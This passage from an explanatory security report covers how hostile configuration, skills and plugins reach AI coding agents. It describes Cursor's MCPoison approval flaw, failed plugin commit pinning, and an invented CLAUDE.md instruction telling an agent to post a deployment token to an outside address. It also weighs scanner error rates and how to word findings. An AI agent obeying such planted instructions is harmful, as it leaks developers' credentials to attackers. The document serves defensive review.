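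Invisible characters are among the easier problems for a review to catch. A short program can list every one in a file without interpreting the text, and these characters have few legitimate uses in instruction files. Reviewers should also read the raw file, because a formatted Markdown page doesn't display comments.

### Files that change after approval

A review covers only the files as they were at the time. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, described a flaw in Cursor that they called MCPoison. Cursor asked users to approve each MCP server in a project once, but tied that approval only to the server's name. An attacker could add a harmless server, wait for a colleague to approve it and then change the command it ran. Cursor would run the new command without asking every time the colleague opened the project.

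To do this, the attacker needed write access to a branch the victim used, or to files on the victim's machine, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-54136*. Cursor versions up to 1.2.4 had the flaw. The researchers reported it on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but the researchers found in testing that any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt. Like Codex's review of hooks, this check covers the text of the definition but not any script it names.

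Developers can avoid some later changes by pinning, which means installing one exact version. Git identifies each commit by a fingerprint of its contents, so a marketplace for plugins (agent add-ons) can review a plugin at one commit and record that commit's fingerprint. The agent should then install only that commit.

AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed on 17 September 2026 that commit pinning had failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned commit but didn't check that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code while the marketplace still displayed the approved version. Users could therefore install code that the reviewer had never seen, even if the review was done correctly.

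Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reported four days later that Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 had fixed the flaw, that Copilot had no fix and that Gemini CLI would not receive one. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) gave the same version numbers for Claude Code and Codex in October. A marketplace can reduce the risk by restricting where plugins come from, but AIR Security argues that only the agent can eliminate it, because the agent decides which code the fingerprint refers to.

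AIR Security says the attack needs no user interaction. Sakis adds that this applies when automatic updates are on. The attacker must also control the repository of a plugin that the victim has installed. This is plausible because AIR Security's earlier research describes 925 skills hijacked through their repositories. The company also says the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, but that is the number exposed, not the number attacked. It sells a marketplace that it says was unaffected.

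An installed skill can also change configuration files after someone reviews them. Guo and colleagues describe a hostile skill from a public marketplace that added a start-up hook to `.claude/settings.json` when it ran. A reviewer who inspected the file before then would have found no hook.

### Why no scanner can decide every program's behaviour

Better scanners could close some of these gaps, but no scanner can correctly predict what every program will do. Suppose a scanner could always tell whether a program would send out a token. An attacker could write a program that runs the scanner on its own code, then stops without sending the token if the scanner predicts a leak and sends it otherwise. The prediction would be wrong either way, so no such scanner can exist.

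This is a version of Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can determine whether a program will stop. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs.

The proof rules out a scanner that answers every case correctly, but a useful scanner can still answer many cases correctly and mark the rest as undecided. A scanner could even catch every hostile program by flagging everything it couldn't prove harmless, but it would also raise many false alarms.

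Missing information is usually a more immediate obstacle to reviewing project configuration than Turing's proof. Even a perfect analysis of 0DIN's repository could not have revealed what the DNS record would contain the next day. The effect of an instruction file also depends on the model, which may respond differently to the same text in two sessions.

### How often reviewers and scanners are right

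Kao and colleagues also tested people, giving 15 participants from a European university three README files each, all containing planted instructions. Most participants were graduate students with technical backgrounds. In 42 of the 45 resulting questionnaires (93%), the participant raised no security concern. Participants made no comment on the planted text in 24 of these and criticised only its grammar or wording in the other 18. In the remaining three questionnaires, they expressed a vague unease without identifying the instruction. None of the 15 participants recognised an attack.

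The 93% is a share of questionnaires, not of people, and the task explains much of it. Kao and colleagues asked participants to suggest ways to make the files clearer and deliberately didn't mention security, so that they could find out what people notice in ordinary reading. The result is a good reason not to count a routine documentation review as a security check. It is weak evidence about what a reviewer would find when looking for secrets and outbound channels, and the group was small.

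Several larger tests of scanners appeared in 2026, all of them on skills. Guo and colleagues ran 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 hostile and 4,000 harmless skills. Truong-Le and colleagues tested on 140 skills they had set aside while developing their own system. Wang and colleagues trained simple text classifiers on some collections of skills and tested them on others. The table shows some of the results.

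| Study | Scanner | Hostile skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Guo and colleagues | Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
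| Truong-Le and colleagues | Their own system, including sandbox runs | 85% | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Best text classifier, on unfamiliar collections | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| *SkillSentry* | Its own system, on SkillTrustBench | 96.1% | 4.2% |

Scanners that use a language model to interpret a skill tend to catch more attacks but also flag more harmless skills. Guo and colleagues explain that many legitimate skills install programs, run shell commands or request tokens. Scanners that look for known signs of malware rarely flag a harmless skill, but they miss attacks written as plausible instructions.

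A scanner's results also depend heavily on the test. Cisco's scanner, run without a language model, caught 36% of hostile skills in Guo and colleagues' test, with a false alarm rate of 10%. In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, it caught 91%, with a false alarm rate of 55%. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as flagged malicious if it raised even one alert, which probably explains part of the difference. The two tests also used different skills.

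VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, caught 87.9% of the 703 hostile skills that Guo and colleagues had collected from public sources, compared with 21.6% of the full set. Two accounts had published 81% of those 703 skills, and most of them delivered conventional malware. A buyer who saw only the 87.9% figure would think VirusTotal was one of the best scanners for skills.

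More alerts don't necessarily mean more danger. In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, a set of general malware rules averaged 106 alerts for each harmless skill and 60 for each hostile one. Requiring scanners to agree unanimously would produce a short list, but could leave out most of the attacks. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from one marketplace, and all five agreed on only 33 of the skills they flagged.

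The largest improvements came from running the skills. When Truong-Le and colleagues gave their system sandbox records as well as a skill's text, false alarms fell from 21 of 60 harmless skills to five, and detection rose from 68% to 79%. Adding the results of their static rules raised detection to 85%. Running a skill goes beyond configuration review, and the researchers caution that seeing nothing malicious doesn't prove a skill harmless. Each attempt lasted at most five minutes, and the sandbox blocked dangerous actions.

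No scanner in the table was tested on ordinary settings files or whole repositories, so its error rates there could be higher or lower.

### Ten hostile repositories in 10,000

Most of these tests used at least about as many hostile skills as harmless ones. Real collections of repositories probably contain a far smaller proportion of hostile skills, so an alert there is more likely to be a false alarm.

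Suppose a company scans 10,000 repositories, ten of which are hostile. Its scanner catches 90% of hostile repositories and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It will therefore flag nine hostile repositories and about 200 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its alerts will be correct. If each alert takes 15 minutes to investigate, the staff will need more than 50 hours.

None of the scanners in the table performs that well. The next table applies some of their measured rates to the same 10,000 repositories, assuming that the rates for skills would carry over.

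| Scanner | Hostile repositories flagged | Harmless repositories flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Invented scanner | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 10 | 2,340 | 0.4% |
| *SkillSentry* | 10 | 415 | 2% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 3 | 205 | 1% |
| VirusTotal | 2 | 10 | 18% |

Sentry's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, was 80.5% in Guo and colleagues' test, where half the skills were hostile. Here it is 0.4%, although the scanner makes errors at the same rates. A company that chooses a scanner by its published precision may get much lower precision on its own code.

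An alert from the hypothetical scanner is still useful because it raises the chance that a repository is hostile from one in 1,000 to about one in 23. That justifies a closer look but not an accusation. A clean result lowers the chance to about one in 9,800, unless the attacker tested the repository against the same scanner before publishing it.

The company can improve these odds by choosing what to scan. If it scanned 10,000 repositories from a source where one in ten was hostile, the same scanner would produce 900 correct alerts and 180 false ones. Scanning unfamiliar repositories and recent changes to configuration files is therefore more useful than scanning old internal projects.

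Using a second scanner with the same error rates to confirm each alert could reduce the 200 false alerts to about four, with eight hostile repositories still flagged, but only if the two scanners' mistakes were unrelated. They probably wouldn't be, because both scanners are likely to wrongly flag the same harmless deployment guide.

### Writing and acting on a finding

A careful finding gives the evidence for each claim and identifies what nobody has established. For the invented repository, the reviewer could write:

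At the recorded commit, `.claude/settings.json` has a rule that allows every shell command, and `CLAUDE.md` contains an instruction for the agent to post the deployment token to `metrics.example.net`. In the installed version of Claude Code, the rule removes the permission prompt in Manual mode once a developer trusts the folder, but Auto mode suspends the rule. Nobody has tested whether the model follows the instruction or checked the logs to see whether the token was sent. It is also unknown who owns the address or why someone wrote the instruction.

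"This repository steals tokens" would be shorter and more likely to get attention, but it would also imply that the model obeys the instruction and that data has left a machine. Many people would also read it as accusing the author. If any of that proved false, developers might dismiss the part that was true.

Even without knowing the author's purpose, the team can delete the allow rule and remove the instruction until somebody identifies the address's owner. Anyone who needs to work on the project in the meantime can use a disposable environment that doesn't contain the real token. These steps cause little trouble even if the line turns out to be an innocent mistake.

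If a developer has already run an agent in the folder, the team should look for the address in the agent's session record and the network logs. It should replace the token unless it has good evidence that the token stayed on the machine, because replacing it usually takes less work than a long investigation. Testing the model can help the team decide how urgently to warn other users, but it can't show what happened in an earlier session. The team should wait for evidence of intent before accusing the author.

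Once the deployment service confirms that it owns the address in the deployment guide, the reviewer can record an exception for that exact text and destination. The exception should lapse if either changes, just as Cursor now asks for approval again when a server's configuration changes. The team could also move publishing into a separate build workflow, so that the agent never needs the token.
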